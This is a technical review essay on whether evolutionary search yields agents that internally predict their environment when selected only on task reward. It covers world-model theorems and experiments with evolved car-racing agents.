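# Whether Evolution Discovers Predictive Models That Its Reward Does Not Ask For

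## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions by keeping the ones that score best on a task and varying them at random. The candidates can be artificial agents, such as neural networks that drive a simulated car. The algorithm scores these agents only on how well they perform. This report asks whether they come to predict their surroundings anyway. Risi and Stanley (2019) raised the question in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, asking "whether evolution will discover such dynamics by itself without being explicitly rewarded" for prediction.

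Risi and Stanley used "such dynamics" to mean an agent's prediction of what might happen next. A year earlier, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, had built a car-racing agent around a recurrent network (one that carries activity over from each time step to the next) and trained that network to predict what the agent would see next. Without it, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Risi and Stanley took this to suggest that the network's memory matters because it predicts potential futures, which let the agent take corners smoothly. This inference goes a little further than the evidence, because removing the network takes away the agent's information about the past as well as its predictions, and losing either could make the car wobble.

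Risi and Stanley (2020), in *Deep Innovation Protection*, pointed out that brains came to model the world because doing so helped organisms survive, although evolution did not optimise forward prediction directly. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, started from the same observation. If the biology is right, evolution has produced predictive models at least once without selecting for prediction itself. The analogy with evolved networks is imperfect, however, because animals also learn during their lives. Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*, describe psychological work in which much of that learning depends on comparing predictions with outcomes. An evolved network whose weights stay fixed while it acts has no such second stage of learning, so its ability to predict must come from selection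 on the task score, chance or the designer.

### How evolutionary search works

For a neural network, a candidate solution is the long list of its connection weights, written $\theta$. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, evolved networks with over four million weights to play Atari games from the screen, and they deliberately chose an extremely simple genetic algorithm. Starting from a random population of $N$ networks, each generation goes like this:

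1. Every network plays the game, and its score becomes its fitness, $F(\theta)$.
2. The $T$ best scorers become parents, and the algorithm discards the rest.
3. The algorithm picks a parent at random and adds a little noise to all its weights: $\theta' = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets the size of the mutation. It does this $N-1$ times.
4. The best network of the old generation goes through unchanged and takes the last place.

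Many genetic algorithms also combine the weights of two parents, which is called crossover. Neither Such and colleagues nor Risi and Stanley used it. Risi and Stanley's car-racing population had 200 members. Each drive took place on a new random track, so a mediocre driver could score well by luck. To reduce this risk, Risi and Stanley tested the top three drivers of each generation twenty times before choosing a champion.

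An evolution strategy works differently. It keeps a single central set of weights and samples a cloud of candidates around it. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used, the algorithm draws $n$ noise vectors $\epsilon_i$, scores each perturbed network to get $F_i = F(\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i)$, and then moves the centre:

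$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\left(F_1\epsilon_1 + F_2\epsilon_2 + \cdots + F_n\epsilon_n\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Each perturbation counts in proportion to its score, so even the bad candidates contribute information, where a genetic algorithm would throw them away. On average the step follows the gradient of the cloud's mean score. For that reason Such and colleagues file evolution strategies under gradient-based methods and call only the genetic algorithm truly gradient-free. The distinction is fair, but the gradient in question is an estimate from trial and error. The algorithm never differentiates through the network to find out which weight caused what, as ordinary neural-network training does, and both methods therefore count as evolutionary search. (Nor is either a museum piece. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*,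 fine-tuned every weight of billion-parameter language models with an evolution strategy.)

A drive produces hundreds of images, actions and internal states, but the algorithm reduces them all to a single fitness score, which is all that selection uses. Salimans and colleagues take advantage of this in parallel training, where workers need to exchange only the scalar return of each episode. Suppose that two networks drive exactly the same laps, one by predicting where the road will go and the other through reflexes that happen to work. They get the same fitness, so selection favors neither. Selection can favor prediction only when it changes what the agent does in a way that raises its fitness.

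A feature is incidental if selection did not favour it for its effect on fitness. For example, a network may carry information about the future because its architecture makes that likely, or because the information came along with something else that selection did favour.

### The three-part agent

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent has a visual module, a memory and a controller. At each time step $t$ the visual module compresses the camera image, 64 by 64 pixels in colour, into a short vector of 32 numbers, the latent code $z_t$. The memory is a recurrent network with a hidden state $h_t$ of 256 numbers. The controller joins the two vectors and computes the steering, acceleration and braking from them in one linear step:

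$$a_t = W_c\,[z_t\; h_t] + b_c$$

The matrix $W_c$ and the offsets $b_c$ contain 867 adjustable numbers in total, with 288 weights and one offset for each of the three actions. After the car moves, the memory uses $z_t$ and the action $a_t$ to update its hidden state for the next step.

In the original work, evolution set only those 867 numbers. Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 drives by an agent that acted at random. They used gradient descent on these recordings to train the visual module to compress images so that a decoder could reconstruct them, and then to train the memory to give a probability distribution over the next latent code, $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$. The memory is therefore a forward model in the strict sense, a mapping from the present state and an action to what comes next. Neither module had access to the reward. Ha and Schmidhuber evolved the controller last,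 using CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of the distribution from which it draws candidates. *The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, recommends CMA-ES below about a thousand parameters and finds it usable, with patience, up to about ten thousand.

The original agent predicts because its makers trained it to predict. Risi and Stanley kept its three modules but dropped that training. They used a genetic algorithm to mutate all the weights in these modules and scored the agent only on its driving. The visual module no longer had to reconstruct anything and the memory module no longer had to forecast anything, although both kept their original architecture and names.

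The controller reads the hidden state $h_t$ but not the output layer, which was used to predict $z_{t+1}$ in the original memory. In the evolved agent, a mutation to that output layer cannot change the car's path, so selection cannot act on it. If prediction evolved in this agent at all, it must be in $h$ or in how the controller uses $h$, where nothing marks it as a prediction.

### Four things that pass for prediction

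Whether evolution has found a predictive model depends on what counts as one. People mean several different things when they say that an agent "predicts", and a ball on a screen can show the differences. Suppose the ball is at position 10 in one frame and at position 13 in the next.

A network that *reacts* has only the ball's current position, 13. It can move a paddle towards 13, but it cannot tell which way the ball is moving, because a ball on its way back from 16 would produce the same picture.

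A network with *memory* has kept the 10 as well.

Now let the network store the position, 13, and the velocity, 3. Both numbers describe what has already happened. Yet if the ball keeps its speed, its position $k$ frames later is $13 + 3k$, and anyone with access to the network's activity could work that out. A probe, meaning a small model that researchers train afterwards to read some chosen quantity out of a network, would recover the ball's next position without trouble. This network holds *predictive information*, and in that sense it already "predicts", though it may never have done the sum. (So, for that matter, does the network that kept the two raw frames, since $2 \times 13 - 10 = 16$. In a regular world a memory of the past is nearly always information about the future. Storing the velocity only makes the information handier.)

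A *forecast* also requires some quantity inside the network to take the value 16 before the ball gets there. A linear controller that adds the position to five times the velocity computes where the ball will be in five frames, even if nobody designed it to, and the agent uses that forecast if the sum determines how the paddle moves. The controller in the three-part agent is also linear, so it could compute a forecast from quantities that the memory only stores.

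In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), a recurrent network learned to play a flickering version of the video game Pong from one frame at a time. A single frame doesn't show the ball's velocity, so the recurrent layer had to combine frames to estimate it. Individual units in that layer came to respond to events such as the ball bouncing off a wall or the player missing it. Velocity estimates are predictive information, but a unit that responds to a miss might be a forecast or a record, depending on whether it activates before or after the miss, and a list of the events that units respond to does not show which.

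What a driver sees next depends on how the driver steers, whereas the flight of a ball does not depend on what the player does. Internal activity counts as *predictive dynamics* only if it carries information about future states and also changes with the agent's actions as those states would. A stored velocity can meet the first condition without meeting the second. The term *world model* is looser, and covers any internal structure from which one could predict the environment's dynamics, whether it is in a separate module or spread through the network.

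An agent's behaviour is a poor guide to which of these it has. Ha and Schmidhuber cite the baseball batter, who must start the swing before seeing where the ball has got to, and so must rely on a prediction. Brown University (2010) reported experiments in which volunteers chased computer-generated balls in virtual reality. The results indicated that outfielders do not work out where a high fly ball will land, even though catching one looks like a better example of prediction than batting. They run so as to cancel the ball's apparent acceleration in their field of view, which brings them to the right place. This requires a little memory, because acceleration can only be detected over time, but no forecast. Arthur, Vine and colleagues (2024) describe wide disagreement over whether people intercepting moving objects use predictive models or need only continuous coupling to the target, and they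 note that skilled cricketers look ahead to where a bouncing ball will be.

Butz and colleagues made a related distinction for artificial systems. In implicit anticipation, evolution or a designer has produced a reactive controller that fits its surroundings so well that it seems to act with foresight, though it has no knowledge of consequences. In explicit anticipation, present behaviour depends on a representation of the future. The distinction is useful but coarse, because the network that stores a velocity falls between the two categories, as real findings often do. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026), for example, the internal activity of learned agents carried weak-to-moderate information about future events, and the paper explicitly declines to call this an exact world model.

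### Three degrees of indirectness

"Without being rewarded for it" is also ambiguous, because an agent may be able to earn reward only by predicting, even when the reward function has no term for prediction. It helps to separate three cases.

In the simplest case, *the reward measures prediction*. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the memory this way. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) also rewards prediction, but uses an evolution strategy. It pretrains language models, scoring them on how well they predict text, and finds that this needs very large populations. Such evolutionary results show that evolutionary search can build a predictor when rewarded for prediction, but not whether it would build one without that reward.

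Other tasks *cannot be done without prediction*. The reward contains no term for accuracy, but every agent that scores well must hold predictive information, so selecting for the score indirectly selects for prediction. Any claim that a task is of this kind needs its own argument, and whether the claim is true depends as much on what the agent observes as on the task. Pong requires a recurrent memory if the network receives one frame at a time, but not if it receives the last ten together. The amount of prediction needed also matters. Freeman and colleagues show that a controller designed for badly wrong physics will very often balance a pole on a cart under the real physics as well.

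In the remaining case *prediction merely helps*, and evolution may produce a different solution, perhaps a clumsier one. Car racing seems to be such a task, since Ha and Schmidhuber's agent could still get round the track using the latent code alone. Risi and Stanley had this sort of problem in mind when they called it "harder" to get agents that learn to predict what matters for their survival without an explicit reward for predicting.

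Changing one setting can move an experiment from one case towards another. Freeman and colleagues let an agent see its true surroundings at only some time steps. At the others, it had to rely on an internal model, which they trained only on task reward. The agent came to depend on the model when real observations were few, but when there were many it could do the task without one, and no useful model formed.

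We can sort the evidence from evolved game players, robots, gene networks and microbes by these degrees. If a predictor evolves where the task requires one, that shows random variation and a single score are enough to find it. If a predictor evolves where prediction merely helps, that would be a stronger result, but it is harder to establish because the agent could have managed without predicting, so the feature may be incidental.

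## What the theorems say about when success requires a predictive model

Several researchers have tried to prove that, for whole classes of tasks, an agent cannot succeed without a model of its surroundings. Where such a theorem holds, any successful agent that evolution finds must contain a model, and we can know this without inspecting its network. What the existing theorems establish depends on how they define a model and how capable the agent must be for them to apply.

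### The good regulator theorem and its repair

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" is a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Taken literally, the title means that a thermostat, a bacterium or an evolved racing driver must contain some model of whatever it controls.

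Conant and Ashby proved much less than their title suggests. They called a regulator a model if it has one response for each state of the system, and they measured good regulation by how little the outcome varied. They showed that the best regulators are models in this sense, once needlessly complicated ones are excluded. A regulator that chooses at random between two equally good responses does just as well but isn't a model, so the theorem covers only some good regulators, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that the response may be the same in every state. A valve rusted open would then count as a model of the boiler if open happened to be the best setting. A table of states and responses also contains no information about what happens next,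 so an agent that merely reacts would count as a model too.

Virgo and colleagues repaired the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. In their version, the agent and its environment are two machines that take turns. The agent's internal state determines its action, the action changes the environment, the environment returns a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's internal state. An observer picks the *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it. The observer can then interpret the agent in state $x$ as "believing" that the environment is in one of the states that the collection pairs with $x$.

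A thermostat makes this concrete. Suppose the room gains a degree each minute while the heater is on and loses a degree while it is off, and the thermostat switches off on reading 24 and on again on reading 20. Once started in this range, the pair cycles for ever through heating at 20 to 23 degrees and idling at 21 to 24. The observer can credit the heating thermostat with the belief that the room is somewhere from 20 to 23 degrees, and the idle one with the belief that it is somewhere from 21 to 24. These beliefs also change as they should. If the thermostat is heating and then reads 24, it goes idle, and the idle belief does include 24. (It is vaguer than the evidence warrants, but the definition lets an agent forget.)

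Virgo and colleagues proved that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply success. Their proof covers deterministic machines, including agents that see only part of their environment. Because the result is so general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open and has only one internal state, so the belief the observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop, since the observer supplied the fact that the room warms by a degree a minute. Every evolved agent that reliably keeps itself within bounds has a model in this sense, so the theorem does not distinguish agents that predict from those that react.

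### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues require more of a world model. It must approximate the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, with a known limit on the error, which makes it a forward model in the strict sense.

The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. Its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, takes a goal and the history so far as inputs. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach this state" or "be in that state at the next step", which the agent must meet in order. The goal's *depth*, $n$, is the number of sub-goals. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by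 step or find an engineer and report the fault.

Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent is perfect. They assume a *failure rate* $\delta$, such that for every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi),$$

where the maximum runs over all possible policies $\pi$. With $\delta = 0.1$, if the best possible agent would reach some goal half the time, this agent must reach it at least 45 per cent of the time.

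In the proof, we recover the transition probabilities by giving the agent choices between two alternatives. Suppose we want to know how likely a car is to skid when it brakes on a certain bend. We give the agent the goal of either pressing the left button now and then skidding on at most $k$ of the next ten brakings there, or pressing the right button now and then skidding on more than $k$ of them. The agent cannot influence the skids, so it does best by choosing the more likely alternative, and its first button press shows which one it chose. We then repeat this with $k = 0, 1, 2$ and so on.

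If the true probability of a skid is 0.3, the chance of more than two skids in ten is 0.62, so at $k=2$ a perfect agent presses the right-hand button. The chance of at most three skids is 0.65, so at $k=3$ it presses the left-hand one. The agent switches at $k=3$, so the estimate is three in ten, which happens to equal the true probability here. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ has to switch at the same point, because it may choose the less likely alternative only when it is at least 90 per cent as likely as the other. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ could switch anywhere from two to four. The estimate is therefore less precise for agents that fail more, and more brakings make it more precise. Ten brakings make a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each braking.

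In general, if $P$ is the true transition probability, the estimate misses it by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound on the error is about 0.75 at $n=2$, 0.25 at $n=10$ and 0.11 at $n=50$. The value at $n=2$ guarantees nothing, because no number between 0 and 1 can miss 0.5 by more than 0.5. The bound becomes informative only at $n=4$, and reaching 0.01 takes more than 5,500 sub-goals. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster than this, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus $1/n$. Greater depth can also compensate for a higher failure rate. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible, the bound still falls to 0.11, but at $n=442$ instead of $n=50$.

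An agent can meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned that a rare event ever happens. For a transition with probability 0.01, again at $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 50$, the error bound is 0.021, about twice the probability itself.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then reconstructed the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With questions of depth 50, the mean error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the reconstruction still worked because the agents did well on average.

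The experiment shows that questions about goals can extract a model an agent already has, but it does not show that an agent without a built-in model would form one. Every agent was designed to learn transition probabilities from its experience and plan with them. The remaining error seems to come from the agents' own estimates. Ten thousand random steps give an agent roughly a hundred tries at each pair of state and action, and a frequency counted over a hundred tries will often be off by about 0.03.

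A second theorem in the same paper shows that the requirement does not extend to *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that their next step will decide. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of even a perfect myopic agent place no limits on what any transition probability could be, because the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Their proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

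### Chance, hidden states and changing worlds

The original theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic and sees its entire environment, but few evolved agents see that much. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that acts partly at random reveals less through its choices. If it tosses a coin to decide between the two buttons, it achieves at least half of the best possible success on every either-or goal and reveals nothing, so the extended theorem needs $\delta$ below one half. The limit on the error is also higher, at about 0.19 instead of 0.11 for depth 51, $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$.

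The result for hidden states is stranger, since it holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states and set no deadline, so an agent that cannot find the bend can wander at random until it has braked there ten times. Only the first button press requires knowledge. To get it right, the agent has to know how likely a skid is, though it may never notice that it has skidded. Cifuentes grants that the result disappears if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and that it might fail if slowness were penalized. Car racing rewards speed, so the result might not hold there.

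Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. A goal such as "exactly five skids in ten brakings" covers 252 possible orders of events, and an agent that handles all such goals is already very capable. The simpler goals each offer two alternatives, such as four skids in a row or nine clean brakings in a row, and the two numbers vary from goal to goal. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$.

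An earlier theorem, by Richens and Everitt in 2024, concerns changes to the environment rather than to the goal. An agent that performs near-optimally across a rich enough set of these changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose rain and a wet road always appear in the same time step. An agent planning in this fixed environment needs to know only how often they occur together, not which causes which. If somebody might hose down the road, the agent also needs to know that wetting the road does not cause rain.

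In these theorems the agent knows which task or world it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work this out from experience. Suppose a bend looks the same on ice as on dry tarmac, but ice calls for early braking and tarmac for late braking. Yamin and colleagues proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on both roads, its memory must differ between them when it reaches the bend. They also calculated how large the difference must be. Suppose the agent is certain to reach the bend, the right choice there is worth 10 points more than the wrong one, discounting has by then reduced rewards to 0.9 of their value, and the agent falls at most 1 point short of the best total on either road. Someone who saw only the agent's memory could tell the two roads apart about 89 per cent of the time.

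This theorem fits evolved agents best, because it needs only a single goal and many experimenters vary the world between trials. But it requires the agent only to remember which world it is in. Yamin and colleagues show that the dynamics themselves can be recovered if this memory is also enough to value a further set of goals that test one-step predictions, but selection on a single goal gives no reason to expect such a memory. Where the difference between worlds is visible, as the shape of the next bend usually is in car racing, the theorem does not require any memory of the world.

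### How much one goal reveals

Two papers from 2026 question the assumption that the agent is good at many goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers deterministic agents that choose each action from the present state and the goal alone. It proves that unless such an agent is perfect, it cannot keep any fixed failure rate at every depth. This is plausible because small shortfalls compound. An agent with 99 per cent of the best possible success at each sub-goal would have 37 per cent of the best possible success after a hundred sub-goals and less than 1 per cent after five hundred.

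This undercuts the inference that we could reach any accuracy by increasing the depth while the failure rate stays fixed, but it does not refute the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which takes one depth and one failure rate as given. Lu and colleagues expect real agents to model only parts of the world accurately, and they note that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of dynamics that don't matter to them. They offer a guarantee for one transition at a time, which depends only on the agent's competence at goals whose success depends on that transition. For $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=50$, the error is at most 0.044. Certifying a transition this way requires its true probability, however, so the procedure suits an experimenter who built the environment.

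Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the class of goals is unnatural, and work out what an agent reveals about its environment if it is optimal for just one reward. Optimality for one reward is much closer to what evolution selects for. They start by treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, then calculate how much we learn about the environment from knowing which policy is best in it. With $N$ states and $m$ actions, we learn exactly $N \log_2 m$ bits, for any reward that is not the same in every state.

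For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full description of such an environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities ($20 \times 5 \times 19$), so the optimal policy supplies about a fortieth of a bit for each. It could not supply more, because there are only $5^{20}$ ways to assign an action to every state, and identifying the one the agent uses takes about 46 bits.

An optimal policy can carry information about the world without determining any individual probability. Suppose we know only that action A is more likely to work than action B. This rules out half of all possible worlds, which gives us one bit of information, but either action's chance of success could still be almost anything. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how the agent represents this information. In their setting, the policy just lists one action for each state, so it has no memory and nowhere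 to store a forecast.

### A wrong model that balances the pole

Freeman and colleagues give a case from control engineering in which one goal leaves the dynamics almost entirely open. A cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. Near the vertical, and with a cart much heavier than the pole, the angle $\theta$ follows a linear equation, which in simplified units is

$$\ddot\theta = a\theta + u.$$

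Here $a$ measures how fast gravity pulls the pole over, and $u$ is the push from the cart. A simple controller pushes against both the angle and its rate of change, $u = -k\theta - d\dot\theta$. Substituting this gives

$$\ddot\theta + d\,\dot\theta + (k-a)\,\theta = 0,$$

and the pole returns to the vertical whenever $d > 0$ and $k > a$. The designer doesn't need to know $a$. Any value of $k$ that is large enough will do.

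For a pole one metre long, $a$ is about 9.8. Suppose a designer wrongly believes that it is 20 and chooses $k=25$ and $d=4$ to be safe. The controller will steady the real pole and any other pole longer than about 40 centimetres. But the designer's model would predict the pole's motion badly. If the pole starts at rest a tenth of a degree from the vertical and is left uncontrolled, the model predicts a tilt of 4.4 degrees after one second, when the true tilt is 1.1.

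Freeman and colleagues went further and drew the coefficients of the imagined pole at random. They found a controller that stabilised each imaginary pole and then tried it on the real one, where it often worked. The model's error has to be in the right direction, which they describe as being wrong "in the right way". If a designer believes that $a$ is 2 and picks $k=3$, the pole will fall over. They also warn that few problems tolerate model error this well.

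The example is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, and it shows how much the theorem depends on having many goals. We can infer only that $a$ is less than $k$ from a controller that balances the pole. To determine $a$ more precisely, we would need other tasks whose solutions depend on whether $a$ is above or below 5, 8, 9 and so on, just as the either-or questions tested one value of $k$ after another. The controller also depends on seeing the pole at every moment. If it had to act without seeing the pole for a second at a time, the difference between 4.4 degrees and 1.1 would start to matter. Freeman and colleagues used this idea in their experiments, where they withheld observations.

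### What carries over to evolved agents

These proofs don't depend on how the agent came about. Richens and colleagues assume only that it is competent, so their theorem applies equally to policies produced by evolution, gradient descent, or an engineer. They also suggest that the theorem could explain how planning and related abilities arose in animals, which face many different tasks and may not survive a failed first attempt.

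Most artificially evolved agents cannot be given a new goal. Risi and Stanley's driver, for example, has one task and no input through which anyone could give it another, so we cannot offer it a choice between two buttons. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, however well it drives. The results that do cover a single goal require far less of the agent than a predictive model. They require only a limited amount of information about the world or a memory of which hidden variant of the world the agent is in.

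An experimenter could close part of this gap by evolving agents that take goals as inputs and using average success over many deep goals as the fitness. This fitness would include no term for prediction, but any agent that came close to the maximum on all the goals would have to encode the transition probabilities. An agent with a good average might still fail badly on some goals, and the guarantee would then not apply to it. The 20-state test suggests that a good average is often enough for an accurate reconstruction, but the agents in that test already had models.

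Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the policy contains a model. Richens and colleagues say plainly that it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, an enormous lookup table could list the right first action for every goal. We could reconstruct the skid probability from its entries, though no part of the table computes it. If the table and a genuine planner behaved alike, selection would not favour either one. We can tell which of them a particular evolved network more closely resembles by examining its internal activity, not by giving it goals and observing its actions.

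Selection is also limited in which predictions it can shape, because an agent's score depends only on the situations its own behaviour leads to. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) separates predicting what will happen while an agent follows its usual policy from predicting what would happen under any action, and shows that a compact model for the first does not guarantee one for the second. A driver that always brakes before a bend could carry accurate information about the next second of its own driving and none about what would follow if it accelerated. Its activity would predict the future well while it drove normally, but would not change with its actions as the future does, so it would not count as predictive dynamics.

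## Agents evolved from pixels on task reward alone

Risi and Stanley's racing driver has only one goal, so none of the theorems can establish whether it contains a predictive model, and we have to examine its internals to find out. Risi and Stanley did this in 2019, and soon afterwards they did the same for an evolved agent that dodges fireballs in a three-dimensional game. They concluded that each agent's memory had come to predict. Both agents play well, but agents with random, untrained memories play about as well, and the measurements behind the conclusion could look much the same if the memory only reacted.

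### Evolving a whole driver

The game shows the car from above, on a track of about 300 tiles. The driver earns 1,000 points divided by the number of tiles for each new tile it touches, and loses 0.1 points per frame. The drive ends when it has touched every tile, or after 1,000 frames. A driver that covers the whole track in 800 frames therefore scores 920, while one that misses a single tile scores at most about 897, because its drive lasts all 1,000 frames. The task counts as solved at an average of 900 over 100 tracks. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) point out in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* that a driver can easily wobble around the track for a mediocre score, but an average of 900 leaves room for very few mistakes.

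Risi and Stanley compared four ways of mutating the agent. In the first treatment, each mutation added noise to the vision, memory and controller together, and in the second, it changed only one of the three, picked at random. The third treatment also changed one module at a time, but restricted the latent code to zeros and ones, which gradient training handles badly. The fourth mutated only the controller and left the vision and memory at their random starting weights. Each treatment ran three times for up to 1,000 generations, and each run took about two days on a 32-core machine.

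Mutating all the modules at once gave faster progress early on, but all three runs that mutated one module at a time finished with higher scores than any run that mutated them all together. The binary code did about as well. The agents with random vision and memory never learned to drive.

After 1,000 generations, the best driver averaged 888 over 100 tracks, with a standard deviation of 66 across tracks. Risi and Stanley then ran 200 more generations with smaller mutations and more test drives per candidate, and reached 903 ± 72. Ha and Schmidhuber's original, with its separately trained modules, scored 906 ± 21.

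With a standard deviation of 72 over 100 tracks, the average of 903 is uncertain by about 7 points, so the true average could easily be a little under 900. Risi and Stanley also picked this driver for its high score, which tends to favor lucky results. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, worked from the released code and measured 859 ± 79. Whether the driver averages above 900 hardly matters for the question of prediction, because it drives well and evolved through selection on driving alone.

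Just over a million of the agent's weights can affect the driving. About 756,000 are in the part of the visual module that compresses the image, about 300,000 are in the recurrent part of the memory, and 867 are in the controller. The memory's output layer has about 84,000 more, over a fifth of the memory's total, but these have no effect on the driving because the controller never reads that layer. Ha and Schmidhuber's pseudocode confirms this, and Risi and Stanley kept the same design.

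Those 84,000 weights therefore collect random noise for 1,200 generations with no selection on them. Even if $h$ contains a lot of information about the future, the layer that should turn it into a forecast produces nonsense. At the end of their paper, Risi and Stanley propose letting agents practise inside the evolved world model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agents did inside the original one. That would first require training a new output layer on prediction errors, and it would then be hard to say how much of the prediction came from evolution.

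### What the analyses of the driver measure

Selection never required the visual module to preserve the picture, so Risi and Stanley checked whether it did so anyway. They froze the champion's visual module and trained a decoder to rebuild images from its 32 numbers. The decoder could rebuild different stretches of road, but it failed with a random visual module from the first generation. So evolution produced a compression of the road that the starting weights lacked, or at least one that a decoder could learn to use with brief training. This is probably their firmest finding, but it concerns the current image. They did not test whether a decoder could rebuild the next one.

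They also mapped the latent codes from one drive onto a plane with t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours close together, and coloured each point by the driver's action. Right turns, left turns and straight driving each grouped together. Some of this grouping would appear anyway, because successive frames look alike, one left-hand bend looks much like another, and a reasonably smooth visual module gives similar pictures similar codes. The map fairly describes how the driver sees the road, but it doesn't show whether the driver anticipates anything.

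Tests with altered visuals suggest that selection shaped the vision to the task, though unevenly. When Tang and colleagues added a red blob to the screen, the separately trained agent's score fell from 901 to 446, while the evolved agent's fell only from 859 to 833. Black bars at the sides cut their scores to 166 and 675 respectively. The researchers suggest that the trained visual module, which had to reconstruct whole images, encodes details irrelevant to driving. But when they changed the colours of the road and grass, the evolved agent scored 442, below the trained agent's 655.

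The evidence for prediction comes from the memory. Risi and Stanley averaged the activity of all 256 hidden units at each time step to get $\bar{x}_t$, averaged that over the whole drive to get $\bar{X}$, and plotted

$$\sigma_t = (\bar{X} - \bar{x}_t)^2,$$

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The values were high near corners and low on straights. Risi and Stanley took this to confirm that predicting future images matters most where the agent must react quickly.

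$\sigma_t$ compares the memory with its own average, not with what happened next, so it doesn't measure forecast error. A memory that held a perfect forecast could produce the same plot as one that held no forecast.

The pattern can also arise without any prediction. Suppose a driver spends 70 per cent of its time on straights, where the mean activity is 0.10, and 30 per cent at corners, where it is 0.20. The overall mean is 0.13, so $\sigma_t$ is 0.0009 on straights and 0.0049 at corners, more than five times as high. The corner value is higher only because corners are rarer, which puts their activity further from the overall mean.

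The memory's inputs also change at corners, as the picture swings round and the steering moves, so a recurrent network with random weights would probably respond there too. Averaging over units discards most of the activity patterns that might encode a forecast. If one unit goes from 0 to 0.8 before a left-hand bend while another goes from 0 to −0.8, the average doesn't change. A large deviation also doesn't show that the controller uses the memory's activity, since that depends on the controller's weights, which $\sigma_t$ leaves out.

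The plot is compatible with prediction, but it would have been more informative next to the same plot for a driver with a random memory.

### How far a random memory gets

The memory's predictions are usually thought to matter because Ha and Schmidhuber's agents scored lower without the memory. With only the latent code and a linear controller, the car averaged 632 ± 251. Adding a layer of 40 hidden units to the controller, still without memory, raised the average to 788 ± 141. Risi and Stanley quote the 788, which is the fairer comparison because the extra layer makes up for some of the lost capacity. The full agent scored 906, far ahead of both.

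But removing the memory removes the agent's information about the past as well as its forecasts. Keeping the memory but not training it separates the two, and the programmers whose re-implementation Risi and Stanley built on did this in 2018. Their agent scored 860 ± 120 with a trained memory and 870 ± 120 with the memory left at its random initial weights. The 10-point gap is much smaller than the spread, so training the memory to predict had no detectable effect on the score.

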